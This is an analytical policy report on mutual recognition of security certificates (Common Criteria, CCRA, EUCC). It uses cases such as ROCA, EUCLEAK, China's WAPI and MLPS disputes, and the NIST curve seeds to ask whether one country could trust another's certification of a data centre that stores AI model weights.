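EUCC certificates are labelled "substantial" or "high", depending on how hard evaluators looked for vulnerabilities. The standard grades that search from 1 to 5. "Substantial" covers grades 1 and 2, and "high" covers 3 to 5, according to notes on the scheme by k-candidate (2025). Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates need special authorisation, and their peers assess them every five years. Viou thinks the labels are easier for buyers to read because they directly reflect the search for vulnerabilities.

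This improves on the EALs from B's point of view. The identity card's old label started with "EAL 4", and a reader had to know the codes after it to see that the card had passed the hardest attack tests. A certificate for Larch Hill should likewise state which attackers the evaluators imitated, not just how many documents they read.

EUCC also has to deal with products that change after certification. In 2025 the European Commission amended the rules to define major and minor changes, drawing on specifications from SOG-IS and the CCRA. A and B would need their own definitions. For example, replacing a failed server at Larch Hill should not cancel the certificate, but connecting the building to a second data centre probably should.

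#### EUCC certificates outside the EU

The position of EUCC certificates under the CCRA is less settled. Eurosmart (2023), which represents the smart-card industry, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" before the scheme began. Eurosmart (2024) repeated the complaint and asked governments to uphold the CCRA until EUCC had an equivalent agreement with countries outside the EU. It also wanted companies to be able to keep using CCRA protection profiles after 2027. The amended regulation from the European Commission (2025) still allows certificates under the CCRA members' older version of the Common Criteria until the end of 2027.

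The CCRA and the EUCC now operate side by side. atsec, which runs laboratories and a certification body, describes the end of national schemes and the start of its EUCC projects. It still works with Sweden's certification body under rules for "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". k-candidate lists recognition under the CCRA as conditional.

An EUCC certificate can therefore still count abroad, but the CCRA's recognition limits remain lower than the EU's. EAL2 includes vulnerability analysis at grade 2, the top of the EU's "substantial" range. If other CCRA members apply the usual rule, they will treat a "high" certificate as if its evaluators had stopped at EAL2, unless the evaluators used a collaborative profile. Japan would then only have to accept part of a German "high" certificate that France must accept in full.

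| Arrangement | Members | How far recognition goes | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA, 2000 | 13 countries at the start | EAL4 | Not legally binding |
| CCRA, 2014 | 26 countries at the start, 36 by August 2025 | EAL2, or up to EAL4 with a collaborative profile | Not legally binding |
| SOG-IS, 2010 version | 15 countries in 2018 | Typically EAL4, higher in two domains | Voluntary agreement |
| EUCC | EU countries | Both "substantial" and "high" | EU law |

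The pattern fits the prediction fairly well. Larger and more varied groups accept less, and the fullest recognition exists among countries that share a legal system. A large smart-card industry also pressed European governments for recognition, so trust alone does not explain the pattern.

### Who is outside

China and Russia do not belong to the CCRA. Neither was among the 26 governments that ratified the 2014 text or the ten that joined between then and August 2025. The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, therefore have no agreement of this kind with each other, even for firewalls.

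No member has publicly explained why China and Russia are absent, so the reasons given here are inferences from the rules. The 2000 text excludes neither country, but it requires the consent of every existing member, so one government could block an applicant. A country that wanted to issue certificates would also have to let foreign officials watch its certification body at work. Both rules would probably deter Beijing and Moscow, and Washington might well object to relying on their certificates.

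#### Kallberg's argument

In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik: Trust, Alliances, and Potential Betrayal*, Kallberg (2012) doubted that the Common Criteria could become a global standard because of its rigid framework, fast technical change and the growing militarisation of cyberspace. The argument is also political. A state that accepts another's certificate relies on that state's institutions, and it will do so more readily if the other state is an ally.

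*IEC 15408* summarises some practical concerns behind this. Nobody controls how a vendor manufactures a product after certification, and the arrangement has no permanent staff to monitor compliance. A government that wanted to plant a weakness could leave the evaluated sample unchanged and alter the exported units.

An alliance was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership in the Common Criteria arrangement. In 2000 the membership list looked like a list of allies, but by 2025 only 19 of the 36 members belonged to NATO, and the others included Ethiopia, Indonesia, Jordan and Qatar. Thirteen NATO countries, among them Portugal and Romania, had not joined.

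Some members are on very bad terms. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both signed in 2014. Israel and Malaysia also signed, though they had no diplomatic relations. Cyprus joined in 2025, and Turkey, which does not recognise its government, is also a member. So a simple version of Kallberg's argument, that only allies recognise each other's certificates, is wrong.

But members that only accept certificates don't ask anyone to trust them. The argument is stronger among the 18 countries that issued certificates as of March 2023. Eleven are now in NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. The other four are India, Malaysia, Qatar and Singapore. By comparison, eight of the 18 members that only accepted certificates are in NATO.

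In the hostile pairs, too, one country issues certificates and the other only accepts them. The issuers are India (paired with Pakistan), Malaysia (with Israel) and Turkey (with Cyprus). Pakistan has agreed in principle to recognise Indian certificates, but has none of its own for India to recognise. It gives up little, because it can refuse the certificates for secret systems and need not buy the products at all.

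A and B would each want to issue certificates that the other accepts. The CCRA has no clear example of two hostile states doing that, even at EAL2, but it does offer a smaller first step. B could begin as a consumer of A's certificates for security equipment, buy the same devices to check A's laboratories, and decide later whether to accept anything about Larch Hill itself.

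## The track record of certified products

Before relying on country A's certificates, country B would want to know whether products with higher-level certificates have usually had fewer security failures. Researchers can partly check this for IT products, because most are on sale and public databases list many of their flaws.

### Assurance levels and recorded flaws

The most thorough check is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a project at Masaryk University in Czechia. The researchers collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws. Their software also collects certificates under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, but their statistics on flaws cover only the Common Criteria.

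Certificates and database entries share no identifier, so the software had to compare names. For each flaw, the database lists the maker, name and version of every affected product. The software accepted a match if the maker was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product's name was close enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the matches were correct. But the software found a match for only 684 certificates, or 13 per cent.

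Of the 5,356 certificates, 362 (about 7 per cent) belonged to products with at least one recorded flaw. The real failure rate is probably higher, because most products had no matching entry in the database. Among certificates with a match, the share was 53 per cent, but that may be too high, since a product is more likely to appear in the database once someone has found a flaw in it.

Janovsky and colleagues compared assurance levels using only flaws that became public while a certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (products with higher levels always have fewer or milder flaws) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (products with higher levels always have more or worse flaws).

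| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Evaluators' search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Developer's control over changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL did not have noticeably fewer flaws, but their flaws were somewhat milder. The squared correlation shows that EAL accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how products rank on severity, so the link looks more modest than Janovsky and colleagues suggest when they call it strong. They could measure severity only for the minority of products with a recorded flaw.

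Products that had to meet stricter requirements for fixing reported flaws had slightly more recorded flaws, although the study tested only whether stricter requirements were correlated with fewer flaws. Vendors with good procedures may report more of the flaws they find. If so, a government that judged A's data centres by the number of problems they reported would punish the most candid companies.

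#### Other explanations

The comparison leaves out smart cards, which hold 72 per cent of the active certificates at EAL4 or above. This was reasonable, because smart-card makers rarely report flaws to the database, and the researchers found only two smart-card flaws in it, affecting 23 certificates. But with smart cards excluded, the correlations provide little evidence about most products certified at that level.

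Differences in how much researchers study each product could distort the figures. Valuable and widely used products look worse because they attract more study, while secure chips look better because few people have the equipment and skill to test them. The type of product also matters. An operating system has far more code than a simple network device, and so more places for flaws, whatever its certificate.

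The study also had no comparison group of uncertified products. Certified products had much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software, but this doesn't show whether they had them less often. The figures therefore can't establish that certification prevents flaws, only that products examined more deeply tended to have somewhat milder ones.

Some of the recorded flaws may be in parts of a product that evaluators never examined. For example, one certificate for a network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything to the camera's local network. If someone broke in by connecting a device to that network, the certificate would still be accurate, but a buyer would be right to call the break-in a failure.

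### When certified products share components

A smart card usually combines a certified chip with software that runs on it. The card's certificate refers to the chip's certificate, so the evaluators don't have to examine the chip again. In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues traced such references among 5,394 certified products. They trained a program to distinguish references to a reused component from references to an older version of the same product, and it had an error rate of about 10 per cent.

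In November 2023, 23 per cent of all smart cards with a valid certificate relied on ten products, all of them chips. Chips that many other products relied on tended to have higher assurance levels. A flaw in one highly certified chip can therefore undermine dozens of certificates, including some issued in other countries.

In the earlier examples, p was the chance that a single certificate was wrong. B's calculation becomes more complicated if all of A's data centres use the same encryption device, because one flaw could make all their certificates wrong on the same day.

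To limit the risk from old components, the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues checked how often smart-card certificates relied on anything older. In the Netherlands 1 per cent did, compared with 19 per cent in France, 23 per cent in Germany and 57 per cent in Spain. The French figure fell to 4 per cent for certificates issued since 2020. The researchers had no clear explanation, and some reassessments may have gone unpublished. But the authorities in these four countries reused each other's site audits, so even close partners seem to have tolerated large differences in how old the evidence was.

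### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

In January 2017 a group of mostly Czech and Slovak researchers discovered that software on chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak secret keys. The flaw, known as ROCA, could allow someone who knew only an identity card's public key to work out its secret key and forge the owner's signature. The researchers told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before going public (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017, *ROCA*).

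The certificates covered the flawed software. German certificates for the chips listed it by version number, and devices containing it had held certificates above EAL5 since at least 2012. Estonia's identity card had its own certificate from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, so Estonia was relying on another country's certificate, as B would be.

Large affected customers were supposed to hear before the public did, either from their card vendor or through confidential notices under the EU's rules on electronic identification. The first warning to reach Estonia was a notice that Austria sent to all EU members on 20 June. It named two affected products from another company but did not mention Infineon. Estonian officials decided that it did not concern their cards, according to *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, a report in the Estonian newspaper Postimees. A representative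 of Gemalto, which made the cards, later said that he had also told Estonia in June, but the authorities replied that his information had been very vague. Estonia learned of the problem from the researchers in late August, almost seven months after Infineon did.

Austria had already shut down its affected cards in June. In early November, Estonia blocked the electronic functions of 760,000 cards (SC Magazine, *Estonia suspends national 760000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*). People could still show the cards as identification, and could update them to restore the electronic functions. Slovakia also had to cancel the digital credentials on its cards (Lupa.cz, *Zranitelnost ROCA*, 2017).

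Estonia's review concluded that vendor notification and the international warning system had both failed. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) explains that the warning system was designed for incidents that had already done harm, not for flaws that nobody was known to have exploited. According to the review, the flaw affected 800,000 Estonian cards, out of at least a billion affected chips worldwide.

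Better use of the certificates might have helped, but it would not have been easy. In a 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues started from the two products in the Austrian notice and followed the references between certificates. They reached two chips and more than 100 other certificates, but not the one for Estonia's card, because that card used a different chip with the same software. Finding it required an expert to realise that the software version was the relevant detail.

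Public records don't give reasons when a certificate ends, so it is hard to tell whether any certification body withdrew one because of ROCA. Estonia sought compensation from the manufacturer, Gemalto, not from the bodies that had certified the chip and the card. Postimees reported that the claim was for nearly €20 million.

### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

Another flaw in Infineon chips survived even longer. In 2024 Thomas Roche, a French security researcher, found that the time the chips took to do a calculation varied slightly with a secret number, which allowed a skilled attacker to recover a secret key. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

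An attacker would need physical access to the device and expensive equipment. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advised people to keep using affected login keys because they still protected against much more common attacks. But manufacturers design these chips to protect their secrets even when an attacker has the device, and the certificates covered the flawed software, so the evaluators were supposed to look for this kind of attack.

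The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were probably far from independent. If they had been independent, and each had had a 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Of the 83 certificates on Roche's list, the German agency BSI issued 81 and the Dutch scheme two. Many are renewals for the same chip, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. Repeating the work adds little if the laboratory didn't look in the right place the first time.

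News of EUCLEAK reached governments much faster than news of ROCA had. On 19 April 2024, Roche wrote to Infineon, two manufacturers that used its chips, and the French and German cybersecurity agencies. Infineon had a working fix by late July, and Roche published on 3 September, before the fix had passed an evaluation. BSI later issued certificates for three security chips with updated software, according to heise online's German news report *EUCLEAK*, which mentions no withdrawals. BSI also said it had shared information through the disclosure process of SOG-IS, the European recognition group, and that manufacturers would inform their customers. A government outside that group may have had to wait for Roche's publication.

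Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to test, but he declined because he could not confirm the repair without the source code. Although outsiders had exposed the flaw, he left confirming the repair to the evaluation laboratories, which can see the code.

### The payment terminals and the defence of certificates

Chip-card terminals in British shops are a less direct precedent. In 2007 researchers at the University of Cambridge found that two popular models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, did not adequately protect card details and PINs, which criminals could use to make a copy of a card that worked abroad. Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico as evaluated under the Common Criteria.

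Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson explain in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that the Ingenico was "evaluated" but not "certified", because it had never gone through the official scheme. APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory that it refused to name. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, helped run the official scheme and had approved the protection profile that evaluators used, but it did not know about the device, according to the University of Cambridge (2008). The case counts more against a private approval that borrowed the Common Criteria's name than against mutual recognition. For B, it shows why an agreement should specify exactly which words on a certificate carry a government's backing.

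The researchers told APACS, GCHQ, Visa and both manufacturers about the problem in November 2007 and published it the following February. APACS neither revoked its approval nor withdrew the terminals. No government had certified the terminals, so no recognition arrangement required anyone to warn other countries. Banks and shops there presumably learned about the problem from the publication.

APACS told the researchers that the "evaluation process did not fail", because the terminals had passed at the required level against an attacker of the stated strength. It also argued that the attack was harder than the researchers thought, that criminals had easier methods and that the requirements had since become much stricter.

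The general defence is that a certificate shows only that a product passed a particular examination on a particular date, not that it will stay secure. This has some merit, because evaluators can't test for attack methods that nobody has invented, and 59 per cent of the recorded flaws in the sec-certs data became public only after certification.

The terminals and both families of Infineon chips were already flawed when they were evaluated, and the evaluators either missed the flaws or didn't consider them serious enough. A certificate that attests only to an examination leaves B with the hardest part of the judgement, which is estimating how often sites that pass are insecure. A's certification body would know far more about that than B does.

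### Flaws that nobody outside would find

Independent researchers were able to find all these flaws because they could get hold of the products. Drimer and colleagues bought their terminals on eBay. Roche worked out how Infineon's software behaved using a smart card that anyone could program, and Nemec and colleagues studied large numbers of keys that cards had generated. None of them needed permission from the manufacturer or a government.

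Outsiders cannot buy a copy of Larch Hill to test, as they can with a chip. If its certificate were wrong, the people most likely to find out would be its own staff, A's agencies and thieves, all of whom might have reasons to keep quiet. A's data centres could therefore have fewer reported flaws than Infineon's chips and still be less secure.

A lack of known thefts would not show that certified sites are secure either. Suppose that each weight theft has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, and that thieves have copied the weights from ten certified sites in one country. The chance that none of these thefts has become public, and that B therefore sees a clean record, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

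B can learn more from the product record about how certification bodies behave after a failure than about how often data centres would fail. None of these cases involved a government that knowingly issued a false certificate, so they are evidence about honest mistakes but not about whether A would lie.

### Certificates for a site that changes every week

Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. If Larch Hill changes its software or equipment once a week, it will make about 260 changes in that time. If each change has a 0.5 per cent chance of opening an unnoticed weakness that puts the site below its tier, the chance of at least one such weakness having opened is 23 per cent after a year, 32 per cent after 18 months and 73 per cent after five years.

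In the earlier SL4 example, B gained from accepting a certificate only if the chance that it was wrong was below 2 per cent. At Larch Hill that chance would pass 2 per cent in the fifth week, even if the certificate was correct on the first day. No team could re-examine the whole site every month. The agreement could instead set different expiry dates for different parts, such as a year or more for the walls and the device that limits outgoing data, and a few weeks for software and access lists. Auditors might renew the certification of software and access lists using the kind of automatic records that Guo and Tomlinson propose.

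Certificates should lapse automatically when re-examination is late, because the German figures suggest that a deadline alone doesn't ensure it happens on time. A different laboratory should do at least some of the re-examinations, perhaps one that B picks from an agreed list.

Someone also has to decide which changes require a new evaluation. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can make minor changes through a maintenance update without one. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which a flaw had emerged since certification. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the instructions to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several, flaws were dismissed as outside the certified part of the product, and the reasons were given only in an unpublished report.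 If A could classify changes at Larch Hill in the same way, B would need access to the reasons, at least for a random sample of changes.

#### Telling a rival about a weakness

Estonia's experience suggests two rules for warnings. The deadline for warning B should be counted from the day A's company or certification body learns of a flaw, not from the first proven theft. The warning should also name the faulty component and its version, so that B can trace every site that uses it. Each certificate would therefore need to list the site's security components, though B might see only part of the list.

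If A promptly gave its rival B the details of an unrepaired flaw at Larch Hill, though, B's intelligence service could exploit it before A fixed it. A could instead suspend the certificate at once and explain why after the repair. The suspension would still reveal that the site might be vulnerable, so A would be tempted to delay it. If suspensions were frequent and routine, for example whenever a re-examination was late, a spy would learn less from any one of them.

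If A finds a flaw in a component that both countries use and keeps quiet, B's data centres will stay exposed too. A might prefer this so that it can exploit the flaw. An agreement could require warnings about shared components, but B would have little chance of proving that A had known about the flaw.

#### Withdrawing a certificate

Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, only two of which had a recorded flaw. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest ended because of a security problem, a clerical error or a commercial decision. The researchers recommend that schemes give a reason whenever a certificate ends. Their later study describes four certificates that were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered. The vendor quickly obtained new ones based on the earlier evaluation results. That may have been sound, but B would want any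 replacement certificate to state what had changed.

Withdrawal also achieves less for weights than for products. Estonia could update its cards and make the old keys useless, but A cannot recall a model that someone has already copied. A notice of withdrawal for Larch Hill should therefore include the earliest date the weakness could have existed, and B should treat every model stored there since then as possibly stolen. If the flaw were as old as EUCLEAK, that would include every model the site had ever held.

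## Disputes over foreign security schemes

Governments have also disagreed over what a foreign company must do to get a certificate. Three of the best-known disputes concern Chinese rules, and a fourth concerns an EU scheme for cloud services. A and B could avoid such disputes by agreeing on a good standard if technical requirements were the cause, but a shared standard would not be enough if companies objected mainly to revealing secrets or to rules about company ownership.

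These disputes are an unrepresentative sample. They are well documented because senior officials got involved and a lot of trade was at stake. Rules that foreign companies quietly accepted, and disputes that two governments settled in private, leave few records. Most detailed accounts of the Chinese cases also come from American officials, companies and lawyers, so even China's arguments are recorded mainly in American notes of meetings.

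### WAPI: encryption through approved partners

In May 2003 China issued two compulsory security standards requiring all wireless network equipment sold in the country to use an encryption system called WAPI instead of the one in Wi-Fi, the international standard. The rule was due to take effect in December, but China postponed it to June 2004 after talks with the industry, according to a timeline in *WAPI*, a lobbyist's conference presentation (Rollins, 2004).

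Chinese officials said that Wi-Fi was not secure enough. They objected to WEP, the part of Wi-Fi that protected traffic from eavesdroppers (Updegrove, 2004, *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*). They had a point, since the IEEE, the engineering institute behind Wi-Fi, was already working on stronger protection.

Foreign companies objected mainly to the way China planned to distribute WAPI. China gave the algorithm only to selected Chinese companies, eleven according to the US Trade Representative's *2013 Report to Congress* (2013) and 24 according to Updegrove. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work through one of these companies, some of which were its competitors, and give it technical details of its products. WEP's weakness was a good reason to require better encryption, but not to let only a few domestic companies supply it.

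In March 2004 US Secretary of State Colin Powell and two colleagues protested against China's WAPI requirement in a letter to two Chinese vice-premiers. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom announced that they would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. On 21 April, after a day of talks in Washington, China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It would instead work to fit WAPI into international standards (The Register, 2004). China made no concession on a tax rebate for domestic chips, which Washington also opposed, according to IT World Canada's *Despite shelving WAPI, China stands firm on chip tax*.

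Updegrove suspects that the chip companies put more pressure on China than the US government did. Many computers in China already used Intel's Wi-Fi equipment, and with the deadline six weeks away, China may have realised it would lose the most.

China submitted WAPI to ISO as a voluntary standard, but ISO's members voted it down in March 2006. In 2009 Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they would approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if the phones also supported WAPI. They acknowledged that no published rule required this, and USTR found them still applying the condition in 2011. An agreement between A and B would therefore have to cover what officials demand in practice as well as what the rules require.

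### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to use technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary. A government that makes a product standard compulsory must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also requires governments to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products.

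In *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), Cromer argued that WAPI was inconsistent with all three obligations. Wi-Fi was an international standard whether or not China accepted it. China could have licensed WAPI to any company on equal terms, so the partner rule restricted trade more than security required. Foreign companies also had to negotiate for access that the selected Chinese companies received freely. But a country bringing a complaint would have had to prove that Wi-Fi was good enough for China's purposes, and WEP's weakness would have made that harder.

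A government that breaks these rules can still invoke an exception. GATT's Article XX covers a list of public aims, but the government must show that its measure was necessary and did not discriminate arbitrarily. Cromer thought WAPI would fail on both counts. Article XXI, the security exception, requires much less. Under one clause, no member has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests.

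The words "it considers" appear to leave the judgement to the government that wants the exception. When Cromer wrote, no WTO ruling had interpreted the article, so China might have won by arguing that it alone could judge what its security required. But that reading would let a government excuse almost any protectionist rule by calling it a security measure. Because the dispute was settled in 2004, nobody had to decide the point. Governments still argue about it, and in 2024 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing the WTO's security exceptions, according to the trade website Djaghe.

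WTO rules would probably not help B at Larch Hill, because B is not buying or selling anything there. But A would surely want a security exception like Article XXI in any agreement about weights, and an exception that broad would let A refuse every awkward question. As a compromise, A could keep the right to withhold information, and B could suspend recognition until A offered another way to check what the information would have shown.

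### Compulsory certification and the fear for source code

China's next scheme would require foreign companies to submit their products for testing, but not to take a partner. In August 2007 China notified the WTO of 13 draft rules for security products, including firewalls, secure routers and operating systems for smart cards. Manufacturers would need a certificate before selling these products to anyone in China. An official announcement in January 2008 set 1 May 2009 as the starting date, according to China Law & Practice's *Computer security rules stir debate* (2008).

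The regulator, CNCA, said that the rules would protect information security. In July 2008, its chief administrator, Sun Dawei, told American officials that a single set of standards, one certificate and one mark would also reduce duplicate testing, according to a diplomatic cable (US Embassy in Beijing's *China Not Yielding on Certification Scheme for IT Products* (2008)). The Americans replied that no other country required such certificates for products in ordinary commercial use.

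Companies feared that a competitor could copy from their source code, or that an intelligence service could search it for weaknesses to use against the product's other customers. Six American industry associations also complained that all the Chinese laboratories had ties to the government.

CNCA had a reasonable defence of its request to review source code. A leaked cable from May 2008 records that CNCA's technical supervisor, Liu Weijun, compared the plan with the Common Criteria, which he said required a source-code review above EAL4 (US Embassy in Beijing, 2008). The review actually starts at EAL4, so China was not asking for an unusually deep examination. The main difference was that an American vendor seeking EAL4 could take its code to an American laboratory, whereas a vendor that wanted to sell in China would have had to give its code to a Chinese one.

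China also avoided one of WAPI's problems by letting vendors use foreign algorithms, which the director of its encryption agency said was allowed if the algorithms were public and passed the tests. However, the agency planned to review the source code of four kinds of product in its own laboratories. When the American negotiator suggested discussing the role of the CCRA, Liu answered that China's requirements already drew on the Common Criteria in many ways. The two sides agreed on many technical points but still disagreed about who would see the code.

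Some companies had already compromised by opening their products to inspection. In 2003 Microsoft gave a Chinese certification centre and seven partner organisations controlled access to Windows source code at a laboratory in Beijing (Microsoft, *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened*, 2003). Huawei later let experts examine its products at an evaluation centre in Britain. Both companies wanted to sell to the host country's government.

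China gave way in stages. In September 2008 it agreed to delay the final rules while experts from both sides talked. In April 2009 it postponed the start to May 2010 and said the requirement would cover only sales to the government. In September 2009 it confirmed that state-owned companies were exempt. When the rules took effect, a lawyer in Beijing said it was still unclear "what exactly must be revealed" (*China Demands Computer Encryption Codes From Cyber Security Firms* (2010)).

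The concession did not last. In June 2017, under a new cybersecurity law, China published a list of network equipment and security products that manufacturers had to have certified before marketing them there, according to Inside Privacy's *Chinese authorities release catalog of network and cybersecurity products*. American companies were still complaining about source code disclosure eight years later, when the Telecommunications Industry Association asked Washington to resist disclosure rules in "China and others" in its *TIA Comments to USTR on 2026 NTE Report* (2025).

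USTR reported in 2013 that it knew of no meaningful Chinese effort to accept results from bodies other than China's own government-run ones. A small exception applied to China's general product-safety mark. China let one American body carry out follow-up inspections, but not the first inspection, at factories that exported to China. Japan and Germany reportedly had two such bodies each. B could propose the same division of work at Larch Hill, inspecting the site once itself and leaving later visits to A's auditors. However, the first inspection would reveal the most, so A would probably prefer the reverse.

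### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) is closer to Larch Hill than WAPI or the product certificates are, because it grades whole computer systems in operation. China issued the scheme's rules in June 2007. Each system belongs to one of five levels, depending on how much damage a breach could do to social order, the public interest and national security, with level 5 for the most sensitive.

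RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers a site could withstand, while MLPS levels are based on the harm a breach would cause. MLPS level 3 therefore has no fixed RAND equivalent. A Chinese data centre might be placed at level 4, for example, because the theft of its model would gravely harm national security. Its owner would have to meet strict requirements, but the level alone would not show which attackers the site could withstand.

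A and B could combine the two approaches by using the likely harm to decide which tier a site needs. For example, they could require SL4 for any model whose theft would endanger national security. They would first have to agree whose security counts. MLPS measures harm to China, so a model whose theft would mainly endanger other countries might get a low level.

Foreign suppliers objected to the MLPS rules for systems at level 3 and above. Every product in such a system had to come from a Chinese security company and contain Chinese intellectual property in its key components. Suppliers also had to disclose source code and encryption keys. USTR counted hundreds of tenders with MLPS requirements, from hospitals, schools, banks and power companies as well as government agencies. Many required level 3, which excluded foreign products.

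The best argument for China's rule is that no country should run its most sensitive systems on equipment from a rival's companies, because the rival's intelligence services could pressure those companies. Americans reason similarly, and the draft SL5 standard gives preference to NSA-certified encryption devices. The argument is far weaker for schools and hospitals. Many of them have no secrets that a foreign state would want, and the nationality of a product's patents has little bearing on how easily someone can break into it.

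The United States made less progress with MLPS than it had with WAPI. In December 2012 China agreed to begin revising the scheme and to discuss American concerns, but a year later it had not issued a revision. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes MLPS certification as effectively "a market access licence", because companies without it can lose public contracts and permits in finance and energy. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports that Chinese authorities also hope to make certification compulsory for encryption products in MLPS systems. It finds that this product certification has many requirements specific to China.

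### EUCS: whose law reaches the data

The EU has had a similar dispute for years, mostly among its own members. Its Cybersecurity Act provides for voluntary certification schemes that apply across the EU, but the one for cloud services, EUCS, stalled over whether its top tier should require immunity from non-EU law, as some governments wanted.

If a European ministry stores its files with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, an American court may order the company to hand them over, however good the company's defences are. Supporters of the requirement therefore wanted to reserve the top tier for providers based entirely in the EU and free of foreign control. They consider this crucial for protecting sensitive data, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), the smart-card industry argued for a "High+"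 level of this kind.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google answered that such criteria are subjective, do not make services more secure, and could restrict competition and innovation. They are right that a change of owner does not make a data centre harder to hack. But a government with a court order can obtain data from the owner without hacking, and no penetration test would reveal that risk. RAND's warning about states that use their powers against domestic companies raises the same issue for model weights.

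Neither side won a clear majority. The group of national experts took EUCS off the agenda of a June meeting, and the Commission began drafting guidelines on how member states could apply their own sovereignty requirements (Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*). Since 2019 the EU has formally adopted only one scheme under the Act, EUCC, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*.

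In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2, under which certificates would cover technical security, while supply-chain rules and a further planned law would deal with foreign influence. The Commission promises in its *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that EUCS "will resume" on that basis. The revision was still a proposal in mid-May, when the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked in *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) for a clearer and more predictable procedure in the supply-chain rules.

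DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller technology companies, complains that its members will still have no EU certificate to prove their independence from foreign control. The separation would also be incomplete, because certification bodies could not certify mobile network products from suppliers that the EU considers high-risk, however well the products did in tests.

A and B could borrow the idea of separating these questions. A's certificate for Larch Hill would cover only what auditors can test, and a separate government declaration would list the legal powers A's agencies have over the company. B might not believe the declaration, but the certification body would not have to vouch for its own government's restraint. The Commission also intends to request a scheme for the "cyber posture of entities", which would assess organisations instead of products and could become a better model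 for data centres than EUCC.

### Unexplained numbers from the NSA

Governments can also distrust a standard because of who wrote it, even if it favours no supplier. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, uses the arithmetic of points on a curve such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Many values of a and b would work, but everyone who wants to communicate must use the same ones. In 2000 NIST published a set of standard curves. The NSA had supplied the seeds, the numbers used to generate the curves, without explanation.

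A program turns a seed into a curve by putting the seed through a hash function, which scrambles it in a way nobody can practically reverse, and using the result to set b. The NSA therefore could not have designed a weak curve and then worked out a seed for it, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, trying a million random seeds would have given it a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such curve.

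*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examines how much effort it would take to plant a weakness in an elliptic-curve standard that must still win public acceptance. It is explicitly not a history of actual sabotage, and nobody had found such a weakness in the NIST curves at the time.

Jerry Solinas of the NSA, the person who could have explained the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves, had forgotten how he made them. He was said to have hashed an English sentence, perhaps a joke about giving him and a colleague a raise. He died in early 2023, and that October Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, publicised a prize of about $12,000 for recovering the sentence.

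Anthropic announced on 16 October, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from timestamps, not from a sentence. According to Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), someone at the NSA started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock in 1997 or 1998. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejected any that gave an unsuitable curve. Valsorda confirmed this method by writing his own version of the program.

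The known rules would have accepted about twice as many seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. In principle the NSA could also have tried different starting times, but two years contain only about 63 million seconds, and several curves came from the same starting time. With a free choice of seeds, the agency would have had about 10⁴⁸ options. The finding does not strictly prove that the NSA was honest, but it removes nearly all the freedom a saboteur would have needed.

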